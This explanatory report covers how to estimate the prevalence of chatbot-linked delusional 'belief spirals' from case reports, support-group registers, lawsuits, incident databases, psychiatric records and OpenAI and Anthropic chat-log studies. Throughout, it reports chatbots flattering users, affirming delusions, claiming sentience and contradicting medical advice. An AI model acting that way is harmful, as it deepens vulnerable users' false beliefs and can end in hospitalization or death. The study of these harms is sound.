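# Estimating how many people experience AI-induced belief spirals from incomplete reports

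## What counts as an AI-induced belief spiral, and what a prevalence figure means

A belief spiral is a series of exchanges with a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, in which a person's false or ungrounded beliefs grow stronger as the chatbot affirms them. Some researchers call this a "delusional spiral", and the press often uses "AI psychosis", an informal label for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use. Newspapers reported a string of cases in 2025, some of which ended in hospitalization or death, but nobody knows how many people have experienced a spiral. Any estimate of the share of people affected depends on what researchers count as a case and which population they use to calculate the share.

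### What happens in a spiral

Most reported spirals start with ordinary use, such as asking for help with a holiday or a piece of work. The person then drifts into personal or philosophical questions and tries out an unusual idea. The chatbot praises the idea and adds detail, and the person comes back with a bolder version. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. Training on human ratings encourages sycophancy because raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, a team under the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin examined 17 cases from the media and found three common themes: a revelation about the nature of reality, a sentient or divine chatbot, and a romance or other attachment.

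For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues read the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. About half the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test based on transcripts from 18 people who reported such spirals, found the same kinds of behaviour in current models.

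A belief spiral is a process that develops over time between a person and a chatbot, whereas psychosis is a clinical syndrome in one person. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) summarises the American diagnostic manual, which requires delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech for psychosis, often with a steep decline in daily functioning. Morrin's cases had clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. The manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in response to conflicting evidence. People can have an isolated delusion without ever using a chatbot, and someone partway into a spiral can hold a belief that a good counterargument would still change. An eccentric belief does not count as part of a spiral if the person held it before using the chatbot and holds it no more firmly afterwards.

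Mania is a state of elevated mood, impulsive behaviour and grandiose thinking that can occur without psychotic symptoms. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people already use "AI psychosis" for mania without psychotic symptoms, and for intense emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the researchers think is closer to a behavioural addiction. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) also distinguish delusions from general emotional harm and excessive trust in chatbots. The line between dependence and delusion is thin. A lonely man can talk to a chatbot every night for comfort without holding a false belief, but he does hold one if he becomes convinced that it loves him back.

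### Three case definitions

A case definition is the written rule for who counts as a case. The three below start with the loosest, and each later one adds a condition.

| Definition | Who counts | What someone must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | A person whose false or ungrounded belief grew stronger over a run of exchanges in which a chatbot affirmed it | The belief, its growth and the chatbot's replies |
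| Intermediate | The same, where other people noticed resulting harm, such as a lost job or a broken relationship | The above, and a witness to the harm |
| Strict | The same, where the person developed new clinical psychosis and had no earlier illness | The above, and a diagnosis and psychiatric history |

Each row's definition adds a condition to the one above, so the count cannot rise from one row to the next. Someone who spends two weeks convinced of a breakthrough in physics, tells nobody and then loses interest meets only the loose definition. Hudon and Stip mention a 47-year-old Canadian who came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after a chatbot repeatedly validated his ideas. He meets the loose definition, but whether he meets the others depends on what the people around him noticed and whether a clinician diagnosed psychosis.

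*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who seems to meet all three. Ms. A was 26 and had never had psychosis or mania when she became convinced that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She entered a psychiatric hospital in an agitated state. But she had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. If "no earlier illness" means no mental illness of any kind, the strict count excludes one of the best-documented cases. "No earlier psychosis or mania" is the more useful reading, and a case definition has to state it explicitly.

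The definitions also differ in who can apply them. Chat logs alone may be enough to apply the loose definition. The intermediate definition needs an observer, so it misses people who live alone and have cut off their friends, even though withdrawal from others is a recurrent feature of the reported cases. The strict definition excludes anyone who never sees a clinician, however ill they are, and anyone with an established psychotic illness that a chatbot made much worse.

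### What "induced" claims

Calling a spiral "induced" means claiming that, without the chatbot, the person would not have developed these symptoms, or would have developed them later or less severely. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a single patient without the chatbot. Before her first episode, Ms. A had a 36-hour sleep deficit from working on call, was taking a prescription stimulant, and spent a sleepless night with the chatbot. Her delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, resumed long chatbot sessions and lost sleep to air travel. The suspected causes occurred together both times, so although her chat log proves that the chatbot encouraged her, it cannot prove that she would have stayed well without it.

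John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, has proposed with two co-authors that clinicians classify cases by the chatbot's role. He explains the roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone who was not likely to develop them. It is an amplifier if it worsens an illness that already exists, as when a patient who has been managing well stays up all night in a sham romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and withdraws from other people. And it is the object if the delusion is merely about it. A person in the early stages of schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers; take the chatbot away, Torous says, and the schizophrenia will probably develop anyway. (His fourth role, co-author, covers chatbots that encourage risky actions through a story that evolves over time.)

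Without the chatbot, a person in a catalyst case would not have developed psychosis, one in an amplifier case would have had a milder psychosis, and one in an object case would have had much the same illness with another theme. Other themes would be available, since people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions, as *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) points out. Real cases do not always fit clearly into one role. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute the manic episode itself to a substance, which makes the chatbot an amplifier at most. Torous considers true catalyst cases very rare.

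A count of cases does not show how many of them chatbots induced. Suppose that 1,000 chatbot users in some country develop psychosis while a chatbot affirms their delusions, and that 900 of them would have developed it regardless. Chatbots then induced 100 cases of psychosis, though they may have worsened many of the other 900. All 1,000 would look alike on a hospital's list. A better counting method would find more of them, but it would not separate the 100 from the 900. That requires a comparison with similar people who did not use chatbots in this way.

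### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The dispute over the label is partly about this causal claim. In favour of the label, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a recognised name would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use, give researchers common criteria and put pressure on developers. They compare it with gaming disorder, whose entry into the diagnostic manuals raised awareness of problem gaming. They also consider the reported cases distinctive because the chatbot helps construct the delusion rather than merely featuring in it. Against the label, they note that existing diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder may already fit, that the term carries stigma, and that a focus on psychosis can hide other harms, such as those to people with eating disorders. They chose the term "AI-associated psychosis".

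Other researchers use different terms. Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions", which names a symptom, not a diagnosis. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, keep "AI-induced psychosis" but say that they do not mean "induced" causally, an awkward compromise because most readers will take the word literally. They concede that existing reports cannot reliably distinguish psychotic illness with an AI theme from psychosis triggered by AI-related stress, psychosis that is part of a mood disorder, or strongly held ideas that fall short of psychosis. Torous objects that the press applies the label whenever AI is involved at all, which obscures the people for whom it may be accurate.

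The label can also affect the count directly. Au Yeung and colleagues raise the possibility that people will come to interpret their own experiences through a term they first saw online. A burst of publicity could then add names to support groups' registers even if no more spirals occurred. An agreed written definition matters more for estimating prevalence than the name does, and Au Yeung and colleagues call for psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with experience of the problem to develop one through a formal consensus process.

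### Prevalence, incidence and the parts of a figure

Prevalence is the share of a stated population that is affected at a stated time or during a stated period. *What is Prevalence?*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, distinguishes point prevalence (on a given date), period prevalence (at any time in a period such as the past 12 months) and lifetime prevalence (ever). Incidence is the rate at which new cases begin. Ms. A left hospital free of delusions after seven days, and her second stay lasted three days. A survey on a random day of that year would most likely have missed her. She counts as one person in a 12-month prevalence that covers both episodes and as one new case in the incidence, but as two episodes in any count of episodes.

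A prevalence figure is hard to use if it omits the period it covers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) gives two background rates: about 3% of the world's population have a psychotic disorder, and 6% have a psychotic experience, such as a single delusion or hallucination, in their lifetime. The 3% comes with no period, so the broader definition may explain the whole gap, or part of it could be the difference between having a disorder now and having ever had one.

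The population must be defined with the same care, to include only people who could have been cases. To work out what share of Oregon's babies were still breastfeeding at 14 weeks, Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* first subtracts the 146 infants who had died by then from the 48,972 born. For belief spirals, researchers must decide whether to include people who never use chatbots. If the imaginary country with 1,000 cases has 10 million adults, of whom 4 million use chatbots, the prevalence can correctly be given as 0.01% of adults or 0.025% of chatbot users. For incidence under the strict definition, the denominator must also exclude people with earlier psychosis, since they can never become new cases.

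A prevalence figure also depends on whether it counts people, accounts, conversations or messages. One person may have several accounts, a family may share one, and each account may hold hundreds of conversations. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. All 19 people showed delusional thinking, but only 15.5% of the messages they wrote did. Treating 15.5% as the share of users affected would understate that share by a factor of more than six. In a company's data, the share of messages could just as easily overstate the share of users, because a few heavy users can generate most of the alarming messages.

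Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) gives a complete prevalence figure. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026, researchers classified 28, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis, mostly with the chatbot as an amplifier. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is more than five times as high. The two figures differ in population, period and case definition, so the gap between them gives almost no indication of which is closer to the truth.

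### Why case reports give no rate, and what overlapping lists add

Case reports alone can't show how common spirals are, because we don't know what share of cases they capture or how many people those cases came from. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach a journalist or a medical journal, and nobody has good data on the many people who talk to chatbots intensively and come to no apparent harm. Moore and colleagues recruited largely through a support group and press coverage and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so their sample is suited to studying what happens during a spiral but can't show how often spirals happen. The number of reports also doesn't track the number of patients in any simple way. After reading the news stories, Torous expected a wave of these patients in his clinic, but it never came. His clinic also gives only a partial view, since people in a spiral may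 not seek care, or may not mention the chatbot when they do.

Multiple-systems estimation, also called capture-recapture, estimates how many cases went unrecorded by comparing incomplete records. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They net some fish, tag them and put them back, then later net a second batch. If half of that batch carry tags, the first netting probably caught about half the fish in the lake. If hardly any do, the lake must hold far more fish than the biologists have caught. For belief spirals, a support group's register and a hospital's notes could replace the two nettings. Each is a list, meaning any source that records some of the cases, and the people who appear on both are the overlap. The method uses the overlap to estimate the number of unseen cases, the people who are on no list. This assumes that tagged fish are as easy to catch the second time as untagged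 ones, but people who have already told a support group about their spiral may be more or less likely than others to tell a doctor.

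## Public reports and clinical records of cases

The best-known list of belief spirals belongs to the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit that runs a support group for people harmed by chatbots and for their families. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded it in March 2025 while a relative was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that his ChatGPT companion was sentient. In May 2026 the BBC reported, in an article republished by Hiru News, that the project had gathered 414 cases in 31 countries. Hospital records also contain cases, and researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have searched millions of clinical notes for them. Combining such lists requires knowing how people get onto each one and who never does.

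### The Human Line Project's register

*Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes how the project's staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm, then send questionnaires to the people affected or to worried friends and relatives. The questions cover job loss, hospitalization, changes in behaviour, and whether the person believes that the AI is conscious or alive. The answers can often satisfy the intermediate case definition, since a relative may be the witness to the harm, but not the strict one, which requires a diagnosis.

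To get onto the register by this route, a person must have written publicly about the experience, or have a relative who did, and must then answer a message from a stranger. The register therefore leaves out people who keep quiet out of shame, and people who are still sure of their discovery unless somebody close to them is worried enough to post.

Severe cases are probably over-represented in public reports. Brisson said in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he messaged about 25 people in his first week and got around 10 responses, six of which involved a death or a hospitalization. The share of all spirals that end that way is probably lower than 60%, because a family that has lost someone has far more reason to post, and to reply, than a person who spent two weeks on a theory of physics and then lost interest.

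The register's growth is also hard to interpret. The register held just over 240 cases in late November 2025, about eight months after the project started collecting them, and 414 by early May 2026. It therefore grew by about 30 cases a month up to late November and 33 a month after that. Spirals may have been occurring at a steady rate, or the pace may reflect how many posts the project could read and follow up with only about 15 employees and volunteers, its size in November. If capacity set the pace, the total would have grown at about the same rate whether spirals were becoming more or less common.

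The 414 is a running total of reports that combines people who recovered long ago with people still in a spiral, so it gives neither a prevalence nor an incidence. It is also easy to confuse with the size of the support group, which NPR put at around 200 members and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* later put at about 400. Those members include friends and relatives who never had a spiral themselves. Moderators now vet applicants because AI enthusiasts trolled the early group, but the vetting doesn't establish whether a member's experience fits a case definition.

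### Court filings and news stories

The project also refers people to counselling services, lawyers, journalists and academics, so a single case can appear on many lists. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, became convinced in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had created mathematics that could break encryption. He wrote about it on Reddit, and Brisson sent him a questionnaire. He then told his story to The New York Times, sued OpenAI in November 2025 after the project referred him to a lawyer, and became the project's first employee. He also seems to be the 47-year-old Canadian in Hudon and Stip's article. A tally of forum posts, register entries, news stories, lawsuits and journal articles would count him five times if nobody checked for duplicates. He stopped being certain of the theory after getting a reply from Google's Gemini that it was impossible. NPR mentions therapy afterwards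 but no hospital stay, so he may not be on any hospital's list.

Brooks's lawyer was Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington. Hundreds of people have contacted her to blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). In November 2025 her organization and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. This gap between enquiries and lawsuits is expected, since a lawsuit needs serious harm, a company to sue and a client who can bear the exposure. The complaints are detailed, but they give only one side's account.

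Many of the people who contact a lawyer like Jain would not count as belief-spiral cases. Jain's best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming infatuated with an AI-generated character. Infatuation is not in itself a false belief. Anyone who wanted to count belief spirals from court filings would have to check each complaint against the case definition. The enquiries would need the same check, but they are confidential.

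News stories describe the same mixture of harms, with a lot of repetition. Transformer notes in a round-up of published cases that Rolling Stone reported on a man whom The New York Times had already covered. Police shot dead the man, a 35-year-old from Florida, after he fell in love with an AI persona and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. The BBC spoke to 14 people for its May 2026 report, some of whom had joined the Human Line Project. Reporters and this support group find cases through each other.

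### How publicity changes reporting

A man from upstate New York, whom NPR calls James, spent $900 on computer equipment to free a chatbot that he believed was alive. He was still trying when he read the New York Times article about Brooks and recognized himself in it. His friends had known that he was excited about an AI project but not how involved he had become. He contacted the support group and is now one of its moderators. Before he read the article, OpenAI was probably the only organization with good evidence of his case, in its chat logs.

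The article put James on a public list, and it also seems to have helped end his spiral. Publicity can therefore increase the number of reports while reducing the number of people in a spiral. In that case, someone who used reports to measure prevalence would think the problem was growing when it was shrinking.

News coverage also affects when people report their cases. The Pulitzer Center describes Jim, who became severely unwell while talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot. He learned of Brisson's group from a headline months after the crisis, when he had already recovered. If people like Jim come forward when they happen to see an article, monthly counts of reports will reflect news coverage as well as the number of people becoming ill. Few reports will come from a country whose newspapers have never covered the subject, however many cases it has.

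Some of the extra reports that follow a big news story will be mistaken, and others will be true and would otherwise have gone unreported. The total doesn't show how many there are of each. Finding out would require checking the chat logs of a sample of the people who came forward after the story.

### Two incident databases with one supply of news

The AI Incident Database and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both mainly gather news reports of separate incidents, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The two lists are therefore not fully independent, although their editors select and process the reports differently. Both miss most harms and lean towards sudden, dramatic events that someone has reported in English. A person who slowly withdraws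 from friends over a year of nightly conversations is unlikely to appear in either.

Adam Hourican's case shows how an incident enters the OECD's monitor. Hourican, who lives in Northern Ireland, armed himself after Grok convinced him that he was in danger. The BBC had reported his story by early May 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading* repeated a Korean news agency's account of the BBC report and spelled his name "Ourican". The monitor's entry, *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (OECD, 2026), is dated late July. A computer that matched records on exact name and date would count him as at least two people.

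Other entries don't describe a specific person. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* (2025) summarizes "multiple reports" of suicide, homicide and psychosis, but the monitor lists it as one item like any other. Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found 12, of which six concerned individuals, three concerned safety tests and three were composites, including one based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. They estimated that between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations lay behind those 12 entries.

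Mengesha and colleagues treat a count from such a database as a hard lower bound, reasoning that the true harm can't be smaller than what journalists have already recorded. That works for deduplicated entries about named people, but much less well here, because nearly all of the 10,014 presumably comes from the composites, and a company's estimate of how many users are in trouble is still an estimate after a journalist repeats it.

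The researchers are more cautious about trends. A rising monthly count in the OECD monitor reflects growing media attention, growing use of AI and any change in how often each use does harm, and these can't be separated using the count alone. Close agreement between the two databases wouldn't be reassuring either. If almost every spiral in one also appeared in the other, the most likely explanation would be that both sets of editors draw on the same newspapers.

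### Donated chat logs

The Stanford University study by Moore and colleagues covers only 19 people but has an unusually full record of each case. From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and invited them to upload their chat logs. They advertised it on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied further logs with the owners' consent, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The 19 people overlap with the 414 cases partly because the register and the press supplied cases to the study directly.

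That overlap would be hard to measure in any case. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from the logs before handing them over, and the researchers received no ages or genders with them. Every survey question was optional, and only four of the 19 participants gave any demographic information. They were three men and one woman, aged between 30 and 55. These protections are sensible for people who have shared embarrassing conversations, but they leave almost no way to match a participant to a hospital record.

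The team kept 19 logs. It dropped eight others because they were not in English, and some because they were image files or otherwise hard to process. It also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 participants necessarily showed delusional thinking. People who had deleted their chat history could not take part, but relatives could donate logs, which allows a case to reach researchers when the user cannot or will not come forward. One user in the study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

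The logs record behaviour, message by message. The researchers wrote 28 codes for behaviours such as a user expressing violent thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply them to every message. As a check, they labelled 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with the majority of the human raters on 77.9% of them. On kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.566 against the human majority, close to the humans' 0.613 with one another.

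Researchers reread every message that the model had flagged under the two most serious codes for users' messages. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, so more than a third of the flags for violent thoughts were false alarms, even in logs full of disturbing material. Two readers could correct these errors by hand for 19 people, but a company scanning the conversations of hundreds of millions of users could not.

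The study contains no diagnoses, and the logs cover different periods because each runs for as long as its owner used the chatbot and kept the history.

### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Unlike the public lists, clinical records cover a known number of patients. Two teams have searched electronic clinical notes for keywords and then judged what the matching notes described. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* covers the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* is the preprint of the Vanderbilt University Medical Center study, which JAMA Psychiatry published in October 2026.

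| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 53,974, with 10.7 million notes | 215,712 |
| Search terms | "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" | A set of AI keywords, such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" |
| Patients left for judgement | 126, with 181 matching notes | 73, all with psychosis in the primary diagnosis |
| Result | 38 with possible harm, of whom 11 had worsened delusions | 28 with AI psychosis, 17 with neutral chatbot use, 28 with delusions about AI but no documented use |

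The Danish figure of 38 includes patients whose chatbot use may have worsened suicidal thoughts or an eating disorder, so it is not a count of belief spirals. The 11 patients with worsened delusions are the closest match. Aarhus University's *New research*, a statement on the study, says that the study does not document a direct causal link. The notes also described patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

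The Vanderbilt team began with a stricter rule, discarding any record without psychosis in the primary diagnosis. Three raters then read the remaining patients' notes and decided whether each patient had AI psychosis. They also classified the chatbot's role in the illness as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object, the same names used in Torous's scheme. They classified it as an amplifier for 18 of the 28 patients and an object for six, which leaves four for catalyst and co-author combined.

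Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, but the raters did not attribute most of these episodes to the chatbot. Only four of the 28 were classed as catalyst or co-author cases, so in at least 13 of the 17 the raters judged that the chatbot had worsened symptoms already under way or had only supplied their theme. Consistent with these judgments, Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people find their experiences confusing as psychosis begins and look for answers, which a chatbot can always provide. First episodes may also be common among these cases because doctors usually take a fuller history from new patients than from those they have known for years, and so may record chatbot use more often.

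The raters had access only to notes, not to the patients or their chat logs, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system. The study covers one medical centre, whose clinicians began the search after noticing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. A hospital where staff have noticed such a rise probably has more cases than a randomly chosen hospital, or at least staff who are better at spotting them.

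The number of cases found in clinical records depends partly on the search terms. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 patients with AI psychosis, so a search for that word alone could have missed the other 13. Adding "chatbot", as the Danish search did, would have found some of them. But the Danish search would still have missed a note recording only that the patient "talks to an AI all night", or one that names only Grok or Replika. Broader terms such as "AI" bring in many irrelevant notes that somebody has to read.

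The 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI but no documented use are the most uncertain part of the count. Some surely had delusions about AI only because it was a topical subject. Others may have talked to a chatbot for months without anyone recording it. If all 28 had used one, the number of patients with both chatbot use and AI-related delusions would double to 56. Only 29% of the group were in a first episode, compared with 61% of patients with AI psychosis, which is weak evidence that the raters classified most of them correctly. But if clinicians take fuller histories from new patients, this difference would appear even if both groups used chatbots equally.

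### Cases that never reach the notes

A person in a spiral appears in a study of this kind only if three things happen. The person has to reach psychiatric care. The patient or a relative has to mention the chatbot, either unprompted or because the clinician asks. The clinician then has to record it in words that the researchers later search for.

The Danish records rarely mention chatbots. The 181 matching notes are about one in 59,000, and the 126 patients are 0.2% of those in the records. Moore and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health, roughly a hundred times that share. Although the countries and dates differ, a gap that wide is hard to explain unless most chatbot use among the Danish patients went unrecorded. Harmful cases did not necessarily go unrecorded at the same rate, because clinicians are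 more likely to write down alarming chatbot use than harmless use. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, described its cases as the tip of the iceberg.

Asking whether a patient uses a chatbot may not be enough. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that some patients disclose using one but not what they have told it. A note might then read "uses ChatGPT for work", and a rater would reasonably class it as neutral. Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, how often, for what purpose, and with what effect on work and relationships.

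Doctors who ask about chatbot use can recover a detailed history. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he had severe mania and believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job. A search for "ChatGPT" would find him if his notes contained the word. Vanderbilt's rule would include him only if a diagnosis of mania with delusions counted as psychosis.

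Clinicians record more cases when they ask about chatbots more often. In the imaginary country where 1,000 people develop psychosis while a chatbot affirms their delusions, suppose that 600 of them see a psychiatrist, that a third of those patients discuss the chatbot with their psychiatrist, and that three-quarters of the notes on those discussions contain a term that researchers search for. Researchers would find 150 people. If clinicians then learn to ask about chatbots, and two-thirds of the patients discuss theirs, researchers would find 300, although the number of cases has not changed.

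Something like this has probably happened in the real records. The number of Danish notes describing possible harm rose clearly over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write them. At Vanderbilt, four patients with AI psychosis presented in the first 17 months of the study, and 24 presented in the remaining 23 months, after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. That is more than four times as many per month. The investigators note that the timing fits the model's sycophancy, but it also fits the growth in ChatGPT's audience and the spread of news stories from which doctors could learn what to look for. If a hospital asked every patient the same questions from a fixed date, a rise after that date would be much harder to attribute to greater awareness.

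## Estimates from AI companies' chat logs

Chatbot companies have logs of users' conversations, including those of people who never told a doctor, a reporter or a support group what was happening to them. Two companies have used their logs to estimate how common worrying conversations are. OpenAI published its estimate, the 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users mentioned earlier, in October 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, estimated that 0.076% of conversations have a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The two figures are close by coincidence, since one is a share of users and the other is a share of conversations. Neither measures the prevalence of belief spirals.

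### How logs become a rate

There are too many chat logs for people to read them all. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is assigned to review. A company that wants to estimate a rate therefore defines what it is counting, uses an automated classifier to flag cases, has people check some of the classifier's labels, and divides the number of flagged messages, conversations or users by the total.

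Pinterest, the image-sharing site, runs a system of this kind every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), by Pinterest engineers Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, describes how the system estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. The system samples items at random but favours those that many people saw or that another model scores as risky, because a plain random sample would contain too few violations. A language model labels the sample, and the calculation gives less weight to the favoured items so that the final rate describes what users saw. Before Pinterest adopts a measurement, staff compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three human labels.

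The resulting rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that logs can show much that those reports miss. But a belief spiral is much harder to label than a forbidden picture, because a spiral may build up over weeks and look harmless in any single message.

### OpenAI's weekly figure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. To produce the estimate, the company wrote detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and measured how often such conversations occur. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, from which Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated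 a total of 560,000 people a week.

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. It called the analysis initial and said the estimates might change substantially as its definitions, methods and users changed. In a footnote, it added that the system has to produce some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compared this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

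The post gives no rate for either kind of error. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, but the ratings OpenAI published concern the quality of the chatbot's replies, not whether the classifier picked out the right users. The clinicians agreed with one another on reply quality 71% to 77% of the time.

The post also doesn't specify how many flagged messages a user must have to be counted. About one in seven of flagged users' messages shows signs of an emergency if they write as many messages as everyone else, or one in 70 if they write ten times as many. Counting anyone with a single flagged message would include both people in a month-long crisis and someone who pasted in a scene from a novel.

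OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), contains no new prevalence figure. An earlier figure probably doesn't exist, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress in early 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The autumn 2025 estimate alone can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

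Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu quotes this warning in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and points out that OpenAI's post opens by reporting an improvement of 65% to 80% in the chatbot's responses. But OpenAI also published the 0.07% figure, which is hardly flattering. The missing error rates are a better reason to be cautious about that figure than the company's motives.

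### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic disclosed much more about its method. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these on several scales from "none" to "severe".

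One scale covers "reality distortion potential", a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. The model rated 0.076% of the whole sample as severe, or about 1,140 conversations. It also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user ending a relationship because of a false belief or thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. The model checked moderate conversations for these signs too, so the 720 are not simply a subset of the 1,140. Dividing 720 by 1,140 gives 63%, but this is not the share of severe conversations that left someone with a distorted belief.

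The severe category doesn't match the definition of a belief spiral. It covers chatbots that confirm delusions, but also chatbots that provide fabricated information. A student whose chatbot invents a historical quotation has been misled but isn't in a spiral. The category also omits some conversations that look very much like spirals. In one group, which the Anthropic study classes as moderate, Claude told users that they had made revolutionary breakthroughs in physics, mathematics or cryptography, and the users grew steadily more confident. Allan Brooks's experience with ChatGPT followed this pattern.

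Including moderate conversations would raise the rate more than sixfold, since the researchers analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential, or 0.48% of the sample. Many of these are not spirals either, since the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. The rate of belief spirals could be above or below the severe rate of 0.076%, depending on how many moderate and severe conversations fit the definition.

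To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, making 350 ratings. Claude gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is limited evidence that the 0.076% is accurate, because the 0.076% depends on the boundary between "moderate" and "severe", and rating a "moderate" conversation "severe" would still count as agreement within one level.

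The 50 conversations also came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the researchers included extra conversations that looked severe. Such a sample is suitable for testing whether the model recognizes severe cases, but it can't show how often the model wrongly flags ordinary conversations. Even if the model correctly classified 50 randomly chosen ordinary conversations, its false-alarm rate could still be about 6%, nearly 80 times the rate being measured.

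The screening step misses some cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded about 12% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three distortion scales.

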